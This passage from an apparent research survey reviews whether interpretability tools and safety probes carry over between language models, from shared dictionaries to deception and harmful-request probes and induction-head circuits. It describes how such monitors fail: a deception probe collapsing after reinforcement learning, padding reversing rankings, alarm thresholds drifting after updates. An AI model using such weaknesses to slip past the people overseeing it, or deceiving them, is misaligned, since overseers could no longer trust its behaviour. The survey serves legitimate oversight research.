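Kim and colleagues made the selection for the Bus earlier, when they chose the models. They fitted a linear map between each candidate's activations and Llama-3.2-3B's, and checked how often the mapped activation was closest to the right text among 4,096. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored at most 5%. Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo passed. Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B failed. The Bus's results therefore apply to models whose activations were already known to align with Llama-3.2-3B's, and the ten further models that the researchers attached came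 from families related to the ones that passed.

The rejected models may still have the same concepts as the accepted ones, despite the sharp split. Ognev and colleagues included a smaller Gemma 3 model in SharedSAE, and Wu and Che's atlas predicted part of a Mistral-7B model's activations from other models. Finding the right text among thousands is also close to an all-or-nothing test. The maps for the accepted models did so almost every time, even though they explained only 35% to 44% of the variance. The screen may be detecting activations that are badly scaled for a simple linear map, as well as real differences in content.

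All three results are limited to fairly small models. SharedSAE's have 1 to 2 billion parameters, the atlas's have 7 to 9 billion, and the largest on the Bus has 14.8 billion. The shared text was mostly ordinary English web pages, though the Bus also used some code and mathematics. None of the studies tried to find a feature for a model's own deception or its awareness of being tested and then look for that feature in another model.

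### What partial universality costs

If features only partly recur across models, a team can still use a shared dictionary, but must refit something for each model, and the dictionary will not cover all of each model.

| | What the team fits for a new model | Other models needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | An encoder and a decoder | None |
| Universal Activation Bus | Two linear adapters | None |
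| Reference atlas | A linear decoder, then a residual SAE | The whole panel, for every text |

Refitting takes little compute at the sizes tested, and it needs no labels. The team does have to keep the older models or their stored activations, because each design attaches the new model by comparing it with the older ones on the same texts. The atlas needs the panel running throughout the audit, so it is a poor choice for monitoring a model in use.

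Labelling takes more work. The residual SAEs that Wu and Che trained on neutral text had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, and none of these features had a description from the atlas. At five minutes each, a person would need about 245 hours to check Mistral's and 560 hours to check Qwen's. That is far less work than checking an atlas of 65,536 entries, but the work saved is mainly on features that other models share. If a model had a new dangerous trait, someone would still need to interpret the feature for it.

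Some models may not attach to the shared dictionary. In the Bus's published screen, five of the nine candidates failed. A team can't run the screen until its new model exists. If that model fails, the team has to train and label a dictionary from scratch, with no time set aside in the release schedule.

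## Can a safety probe be carried over to a new model?

A safety team that wants to detect one property, such as harmful requests, can use a linear probe instead of a whole dictionary. The probe reads a single direction, so reusing it requires only that direction to keep its meaning. The team can run the probe unchanged on a model trained from the old model, or transfer it to a separately trained model through a map fitted on anchor texts, much as the Universal Activation Bus does with its shared probes. The team can also train a new probe on the old labelled examples, which doesn't depend on shared representations, but the old labels must be correct for the new model.

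### Old probes on a model's successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a larger DeepSeek model.

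The probes had to separate safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe examples were written to include alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained each probe on the base model and tested it only on kinds of prompt missing from its training data.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Change on the chat model |
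|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 |

The representation had changed much more than these scores suggest. Tsatsos defined each model's safety direction as its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones. This direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt was long. Distillation rotated these by comparable amounts, so its effect was not specific to safety.

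A carried-over probe can keep a stable AUROC and still do worse than a new probe trained on the successor. In all eight cases, the new probe's AUROC was higher, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors separated the two kinds of prompt more clearly than their base models did, and the carried-over probes captured only part of that gain.

### Why a 30-degree rotation costs so little

A simple model shows why a probe can survive such a rotation. Suppose that the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds of equal size, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres a distance d apart. A probe that points from one centre to the other gives unsafe prompts a score that is d higher on average. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

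AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the new model's clouds lie along a direction at an angle θ to the old probe, the probe sees a distance of only d·cos θ. The spread stays at 1, because a round cloud looks the same from every side. With d = 3, the formula gives:

| Angle between probe and safety direction | Separation the probe sees | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
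| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

A 30-degree rotation keeps 87% of the separation, and AUROC barely falls because the clouds hardly overlapped to begin with.

In an unrelated model, the probe's direction can be treated as random. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, which puts them within about a degree of a right angle. The separation along the probe's direction would be about 0.05, and the probe would score within about 0.01 of guessing. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of entries, and found that probes moved between them without a map scored at chance.

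On the distilled models, the carried probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the models' own probes achieved, slightly more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts. Real clouds aren't round, and part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores. This estimate rests on only four models, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory.

### Fine-tuning that does break probes

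The result doesn't hold for every update within a lineage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two chat models, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered it by that much in 43% of tests.

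The damage depended on which property the probe detects. Across all updates, probes for private information had a drop of that size in 57% of tests, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes in 8%. Fine-tuning models to remove private information did the most harm to the privacy probes, which is a problem for a team that wants to monitor the same property it is training.

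Oddly, these light updates did more damage than DeepSeek's distillation, possibly in part because the studies chose layers differently. Tsatsos picked the layer where the training prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan counted results at six fixed layers, including early ones, and the failures clustered at particular combinations of layer and property. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present but encoded differently. A map between the two versions of a model, fitted on unlabelled text, repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tried it.

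Reinforcement learning may be a greater risk. *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), describes an experiment by the research group FAR.AI in which ordinary training on coding problems cut a deception probe's AUROC from 0.991 to 0.376, even though the training did not penalise what the probe detected. By contrast, the reinforcement-learning checkpoints in a preliminary run by Tsatsos had barely changed from their base models, and the probes' AUROC moved by at most 0.002.

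### When the ranking survives but the alarm doesn't

AUROC measures whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones. A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a model update can make that threshold wrong without changing the ranking.

Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a team sets the threshold at 2.33 so that 1% of them cause an alarm. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the AUROC stays the same. But about 15% of harmless prompts now cause an alarm, because the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above their new average.

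Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a case almost as bad as this among 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 tests, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other test it fell by at least half, which leaves a monitor more permissive than its owner intended. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed every failure. The researchers returned the false-alarm rate to its target without any new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold.

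Recalibration doesn't help if the probe has learned the wrong thing. Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that saw only the text of the prompt. On XSTest, the best text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. On the base models, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. So the probes responded partly to how alarming a prompt sounds. Some of their success when carried over to a new model may come from detecting alarming language, which is less useful to an auditor than detecting harmful requests.

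### Learning a map from 600 sentences

To carry a probe between separately trained models, a team first has to find out how one model's activation space corresponds to the other's. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) did this for all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They ran 600 sentences from a question-answering dataset through both models in each pair and aligned the resulting activations using orthogonal Procrustes.

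Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two models' activations for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average. The method looks for the matrix R that minimises

Σᵢ ‖R·aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

but it allows R only to rotate or reflect the activations, never to stretch or squash them. This restriction makes the answer easy to compute. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits the matrix Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ into U·S·Vᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains sizes. The best rotation keeps the directions and discards the sizes, so R = U·Vᵀ. The carried probe is then w_B = R·w_A, and running it costs no more than running any other linear probe.

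With 600 sentences, the map covers at most 599 of the 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions in these models, but it still worked well for properties of the prompt. The table shows results for the first 12 pairs, using probes that point from one class's average activation to the other's. The last column shows the share of above-chance AUROC that the carried probe kept for the typical pair.

| What the probe detects | Target model's own probe | Carried probe | Share kept |
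|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Difficult maths problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

Adding Llama and OLMo gave 18 more pairs, which kept 87% to 99%. The carried probes were also useful as alarms. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts, they caught 81% of its unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the models' own probes. When Alpman and Altun instead set the threshold on harmless prompts from another dataset, false alarms on XSTest rose to 31%. The rate for the models' own probes was 27%, so most of the increase came from changing the data rather than the model.

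### Why a better fit made a worse probe

Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, can stretch and squash the activations, so it can match the anchor sentences more closely than Procrustes. With 600 anchors, its predicted activations had an average cosine of 0.71 with the real ones, compared with 0.60 for Procrustes. But the probes it carried over were worse, with an average AUROC of 0.846 over the four tasks in the table, compared with 0.878 for Procrustes. Small neural networks showed the same pattern, and using 20,000 anchors didn't reverse it.

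This happens because activations on ordinary sentences vary mostly along relatively few directions. About 97% of the variance in the anchors' activations lay along a quarter of the directions, so a map can achieve a low error by fitting those directions and shrinking the rest towards zero. Ridge regression kept 88% of the activations' length along the top quarter of directions but only 12% along the bottom quarter. Probes often depend on the directions that the map shrinks. For the maths probe, about 40% of the squared length lay outside the top quarter.

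For example, a probe might have a weight of 0.8 on a high-variance direction and 0.6 on a low-variance one. Shrinking these by the same factors leaves weights of 0.70 and 0.07, which rotates the probe by 31 degrees. Real texts vary much more in some directions than in others, and this rotation moves the probe towards the directions in which all texts vary most, whatever their class. This weakens the signal and increases the noise. The rotation would hardly matter if texts varied equally in every direction.

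Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map at all. They describe each activation h(x) by its angles to the activations of k anchor texts:

r(x) = (angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(aₖ))

Rotating a model's activation space doesn't change the angles between its activation vectors, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's. The researchers combined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to choose matching layers. The transferred probes kept an average of 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC, depending on the task.

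In Alpman and Altun's comparison, using the same kind of probe, this method scored 0.712 over four tasks and Procrustes scored 0.820. The test may have disadvantaged the angle method because it used general-purpose sentences as anchors, while Bakker and Louizos took theirs from each task's training prompts. A team with a stock of typical prompts should probably use them as anchors with either method, since doing so also improved Procrustes slightly.

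### Properties of the prompt and behaviour of the model

For all of the successes in the table, the correct label doesn't depend on which model receives the prompt. A request for help with a murder is harmful whether it is sent to Qwen or Llama. For sycophancy, however, Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt as positive if the model under test dropped its original answer to agree with the user, so the same prompt could be positive for one model and negative for another.

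On this task, the AUROC of probes fitted by logistic regression fell from 0.82 on the target model's own data to 0.62 when the probes were carried over. For probes built from class averages, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71. To find out why, the researchers added an intermediate step without a map, in which they used model A's probe on A's own activations to predict what model B would do.

| | Logistic probe | Class-average probe |
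|---|---|---|
| A's probe on A's activations, predicting A | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| A's probe on A's activations, predicting B | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| A's probe carried to B's activations, predicting B | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first drop occurs because the models labeled 22% of the 300 test prompts differently. This accounts for about two-thirds of the logistic probe's total loss in performance and about a third of the other probe's. The rest comes from transferring the direction to the new model.

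In the last row, the carried probe predicted B's behaviour less well than A's activations did, even though the probe reads B's own activations. If both models had a shared internal sign of giving in to the user, the probe should have predicted better. This suggests that it had mostly learned which kinds of prompt A gives in to, and was predicting that B would give in to the same ones.

Suppose models A and B each give in on 50 of the same 100 prompts, and their labels agree on 70. A probe that flagged exactly the prompts on which A gives in would flag 35 of the 50 on which B gives in and 15 of the 50 on which it doesn't. Even with a perfect map between the models, the probe's AUROC for B would be only 0.70.

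This distinction matters to auditors because they mostly want to know about the model's behaviour. A team can often detect a harmful request by reading it, without access to activations. But it can't tell from the prompt whether a model is lying, hiding an objective or behaving well because it suspects a test, and two models given the same prompt may differ in these respects.

### Some behaviour does carry over

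The sycophancy test was small, with 32 different claims and four models, and other behavioural labels have transferred much better. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which option a model was about to choose in multiple-choice quizzes, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more when transferred to other models. These probes do have to read the target model's state, but the task is about as easy as it could be, because the activation just before an answer mostly serves to produce that answer.

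Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a less obvious label: whether a model can answer a given question. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions and recorded whether each model got a question right in any of six attempts. Probes trained to detect questions a model couldn't answer kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC when carried to another model, even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. The probes may have transferred because obscure facts are obscure to every model trained on similar text, so a probe can do well by detecting how obscure a question is.

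A shortcut like that works only while the new model resembles the old ones. Bakker and Louizos transferred probes that predict, partway through a solution, whether a model will solve a maths problem. When moved among four models, the probes scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.82 for the models' own probes. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they scored between 0.52 and 0.53, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached almost 0.79. GPT-OSS therefore contained the information in a form that a linear probe could read, but the old probes missed it. GPT-OSS has an unusual design in which different parts of the network handle different tokens, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this caused the failure. Quiz probes had transferred successfully to the same model, so the transfer of a probe for one property doesn't show that a probe for another will transfer too.

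### Carrying a deception probe

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) is the most direct test of a deception probe across model families. It uses three small models, from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, and represents each activation by its similarity to the activations from 48 neutral prompts. Nyoma collected honest and false answers to questions about 24 facts, trained a probe on one model and tested it on another. The average AUROC across the six train-test pairs was 0.933.

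A role-playing prompt had told the models to lie, so a probe could score well by recognising that instruction without detecting anything about the model's honesty. Nyoma trained probes on the role-play and tested them on a bluffing game in which the model had to invent its own falsehood, and also did the reverse. The probes still averaged 0.821 when both the scenario and the model changed. This rules out a probe that only memorised one template, but both prompts ask for deception, so the probes could still be recognising that request.

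The prompts that called for lies were also longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer scores between Qwen and SmolLM remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed. The score for the probe carried from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning it ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding itself could be the cause, since Phi-3's activations reacted unusually strongly to it, but a probe is not ready for an audit if a few filler words can reverse its rankings.

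Deception may not be one property even within a single model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained for 16 types of deception, mostly on one Gemma model. For half of the types, the probe trained on that type was among the three best at detecting it. For the rest, at least three other probes did better. Some types were also easy for many of the probes to detect. These results suggest a mixture of a general signal and more specific ones. A team that carries over one deception probe would need to know which of these signals it detects, and whether the new model has the same mixture.

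### Reading a concept and changing it

Some plans also use a direction carried over from another model for steering, which means adding it to the new model's activations to change what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker show that the best direction for a probe usually isn't the best one for steering.

They compared a series of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a setting. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When it is small, w avoids directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

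An invented example with two dimensions shows why the two uses can differ. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in each dimension, and activations within a class have a standard deviation of 3 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. The best probe gives almost no weight to the noisy first dimension and reaches an AUROC of 0.92, while a probe along Δμ reaches only 0.68. But pushing the activations along the best probe's direction would barely change the first dimension, where half of the difference between the classes lies.

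In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were. Each steering direction was applied at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with Δμ.

Probes also transferred between models better than steering directions did. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC. Transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about these concepts less well than neutral text. Nyoma found a sharper contrast between probing and steering in one small model, where adding the deception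 direction produced no coherent lies in eight attempts. A successful probe transfer is therefore weak evidence that a team can also control the concept in the new model.

The probe that works best on one model may not transfer best to another. On TruthfulQA, Alpman and Altun found that moving the last step towards Δμ lowered a probe's AUROC on its own model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it slightly on other models, from 0.81 to 0.82. High-variance directions matched better across models than low-variance ones, so a probe tuned closely to its own model relies more on details that the next model lacks. In this case, a team that tested probes only on the old model would have chosen the one that transferred slightly worse.

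### When to train a new probe instead

Carrying over a probe for a property of the prompt saves little labelling work. Alpman and Altun calculated that a team could train an equally good probe from scratch with at most 4 labelled examples from the new model for XSTest, about 20 for harmful requests and for TruthfulQA, and 57 for difficult maths problems. They recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. Carrying over the probe makes sense when the texts have been deleted, when privacy rules prevent the team from sharing them, or when a new model needs a monitor on its first day.

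Retraining a probe is also harder when its labels describe the model's behaviour. The team can reuse the old prompts but has to label the new model's responses, because the old labels record what the old model did. This is simple for sycophancy, because the team can ask each question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. For deception, someone has to establish that the model knew its answer was false. For a hidden objective, the team may have no confirmed example from the new model. Carrying over an old probe would help most with deception and hidden objectives, but none of these experiments tested a probe on a model that deceived without being told to.

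## Do circuits found in small models hold in larger ones?

A safety team could reuse an explanation from one model to another, rather than a direction such as a probe or dictionary entry. Researchers would work out, component by component, how a small model performs some task, then assume that a frontier model performs it the same way or confirm this with a quick check. This would save computation, because researchers trace a circuit by changing a model's components and measuring the effect on its output, which takes far more computation in a large model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in open models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and left out two larger models from the same family to save computation.

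An explanation of a circuit doesn't depend on a model's coordinates, so it could still hold after changes that make a probe useless. But it fails if the new model performs the task in a different way, and it misleads if the new model has the same circuit but hardly relies on it.

### How two attention heads complete a pattern

The strongest evidence for the plan comes from induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. Wang and colleagues found a similar mechanism even in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

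For each token, an attention head computes a query, compares it with a key from every earlier token, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this lets two heads work together. Suppose a text contains "Privet Drive" and later "Privet" again, and each word is a single token. A previous-token head has already added to the activation at "Drive" the information that "Privet" came before it. The induction head's keys depend on that information, so its query from the second "Privet" matches best at "Drive", and the head raises the probability of "Drive" as the next token.

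This works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues could test for it with a repeated sequence of random tokens. They call a head an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability. Induction heads can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" once they had induction heads.

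The induction head needs the previous-token head's output, so the two must be in different layers. Models with one layer never developed induction heads. To check that this was the obstacle, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key before it:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key of token j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This change serves the same function as the previous-token head, and one-layer models with it learned to use repeated patterns.

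### From 13 million parameters to 13 billion

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer. In the larger models, the heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models became much better at using context, which the researchers measured as the drop in prediction error from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. That drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

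"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but its evidence is weaker for larger models. In small models, removing the heads reduced in-context learning. The paper reports no such removals in its main series of models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The evidence there is mostly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. The paper also warns that large models often behave very differently from small ones.

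In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed the random-token test did more than copy, which a researcher who knew only the small-model circuit would have missed. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another handled lists such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

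The random-token test also can't identify the mechanism behind the behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Privet" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. A head that uses either mechanism would attend to "Drive" and pass the test.

Later work on open models confirms that the heads are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in each of eight small models, the best head scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on the test, where a random head would score about 0.01. Removing that head damaged the model's ability to continue repeated text, but removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, did comparable or greater damage. In the smallest model, the loss was 2.16 for the MLP block and 1.41 for the head. The heads therefore only partly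 explain this ability, even in small models.

### The same heads with a smaller role

In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 open models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head produces a compact summary of the task. If a prompt lists ten words with their opposites, the summary stands for something like "give the opposite".

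To find these heads, they took a head's average output â on correct prompts for a task. They inserted it while the model read a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how much the correct answer y gained:

score = f(shuffled prompt, with â inserted)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

where f(…)[y] is the model's output for y. The two kinds of head barely overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both.

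Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads hurt accuracy a great deal, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Someone who studied few-shot learning only in that smallest model would therefore overestimate how much induction heads contribute to it in the larger models, even though those models also have induction heads.

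The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. On their measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though this gap shrank with size. The way heads change during training also explains some of the confusion. In the Pythia family, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, and many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Earlier studies that removed "induction heads" probably removed some heads that did both jobs.

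How much a model relies on induction heads also varies for reasons other than size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms Yin and Steinhardt's contrast in three models, but the one that had gained layers during training and the one that runs the same layers repeatedly depended on induction heads more than the third did. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task, while a model with 3 billion stayed above chance. The largest model may have had a second way to do the task, though one model is weak evidence for this.

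### A circuit that outlives its parts

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models. They looked most closely at how models complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, a sentence might mention John and Mary and end with "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 had traced a circuit for this, and the Pythia models use a similar one:

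1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to direct attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

The heads performing these functions changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head started moving names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model kept answering correctly. Near the end of training, the head most responsible for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" was replaced by a head six layers later. A list of heads to monitor could therefore be out of date before training finished.

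The algorithm was steadier. For each step of the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling every component that could influence that step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, throughout training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the known algorithm persists. But they tested only for that algorithm, and with a ratio of 50%, another could be running alongside it.

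Smaller differences could still mislead an auditor. The circuit in Pythia-160M lacks the duplicate-token heads that the larger models use. Copy-suppression heads make the correct answer more likely in Pythia but less likely in GPT-2. Circuits also tend to have more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size, so checking a circuit takes more work in the models that already need the most compute.

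All these models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models to do. Tigges and colleagues think results may well differ on harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions.

### Fifty networks with the same training data

Researchers can compare whole circuits in small networks trained on algebra. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to output the single one that has the same effect as carrying out both in order.

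Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. They call this assignment a representation, a different meaning from the one used for neural networks. The simplest useful representation assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. Two odd rearrangements combine into an even one, because (−1)·(−1) = 1. Knowing whether the answer is even or odd rules out half of the 120 possibilities. A richer representation, with 4-by-4 matrices, can identify the exact answer.

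If ρ(a) is the matrix for rearrangement a, the networks' algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by adding up the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The total is highest when c = ab.

Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, which are sets of operations that combine in this way. But the networks learned different representations. Of 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, most learned two representations, usually the ±1 representation and one with 4-by-4 matrices, while others learned more or different ones. None learned the one with 6-by-6 matrices. The order in which networks learned the representations also varied.

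The general method carries over from one network to another, but anyone who wants to intervene has to find the right place again in each one. In the network studied most closely, removing the products of the 4-by-4 matrices raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the ±1 products raised it only to 0.0009. A network that had learned other representations might not have those 4-by-4 products to remove.

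Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on the same rearrangements and described a different algorithm, built on subgroups (smaller sets of rearrangements closed under combination). If researchers can disagree about which algorithm a network with one hidden layer uses, a claim that two large models share an algorithm needs especially careful support.

### A sum on the clock and on the pizza

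The dispute over modular addition is about how abstract a description two networks can share and still count as having the same circuit. For addition on a 12-hour clock, for example, each number n can be placed on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees. To add 9 and 5, a network starts with 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°.

A clock network adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is 2. In coordinates, this requires multiplication:

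cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° · cos 150° − sin 270° · sin 150° = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

A pizza network averages the two points instead, which puts the result inside the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza*, which named the two algorithms, explains that all pairs with the same sum then fall in the same slice of the circle or the one opposite. Here are four pairs that add up to 2:

| Sum | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
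|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° lie on one line through the centre, and the network only has to find that line, not which side of the centre the direction is on. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) points out that this needs an absolute value rather than a multiplication, and ReLU units can easily compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

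The table also shows how the two networks could behave differently. A clock network gets 60° for all four pairs, but a pizza network's signal weakens as the two numbers move apart on the circle and disappears when they are opposite, as with 10 and 4. Real networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

McCracken and colleagues see the same abstract algorithm in both networks, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem works for a 12-hour clock because 12 = 3 × 4, so the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. For 9 + 5, the remainders by 3 are 0 and 2, and the remainders by 4 are 1 and 1. Both pairs add up to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, so that is the sum on the clock.

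The networks McCracken and colleagues examined add modulo 59, which is prime and has no such factors. But a circle on which each step covers 15/59 of a turn puts numbers that are 4 apart close together. The researchers found groups of neurons that follow this pattern. If a neuron fires strongly for one number, it also fires strongly for the numbers 4 above and 4 below. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups identify it. Both the clock network and the pizza network had such groups, and once the researchers had relabelled the numbers, the pizza neurons looked almost identical to simpler ones.

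Which description is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what to look for in a new network can use the abstract algorithm, which predicts groups of neurons that fire at regular intervals. Someone who wants to predict which sums will be difficult for a network needs to know whether it multiplies or averages. A more abstract description fits more networks but predicts less about each one. At the extreme, "it adds modulo 59" is true of all of them but doesn't explain how any of them computes the sum.

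### In what respect is it the same circuit?

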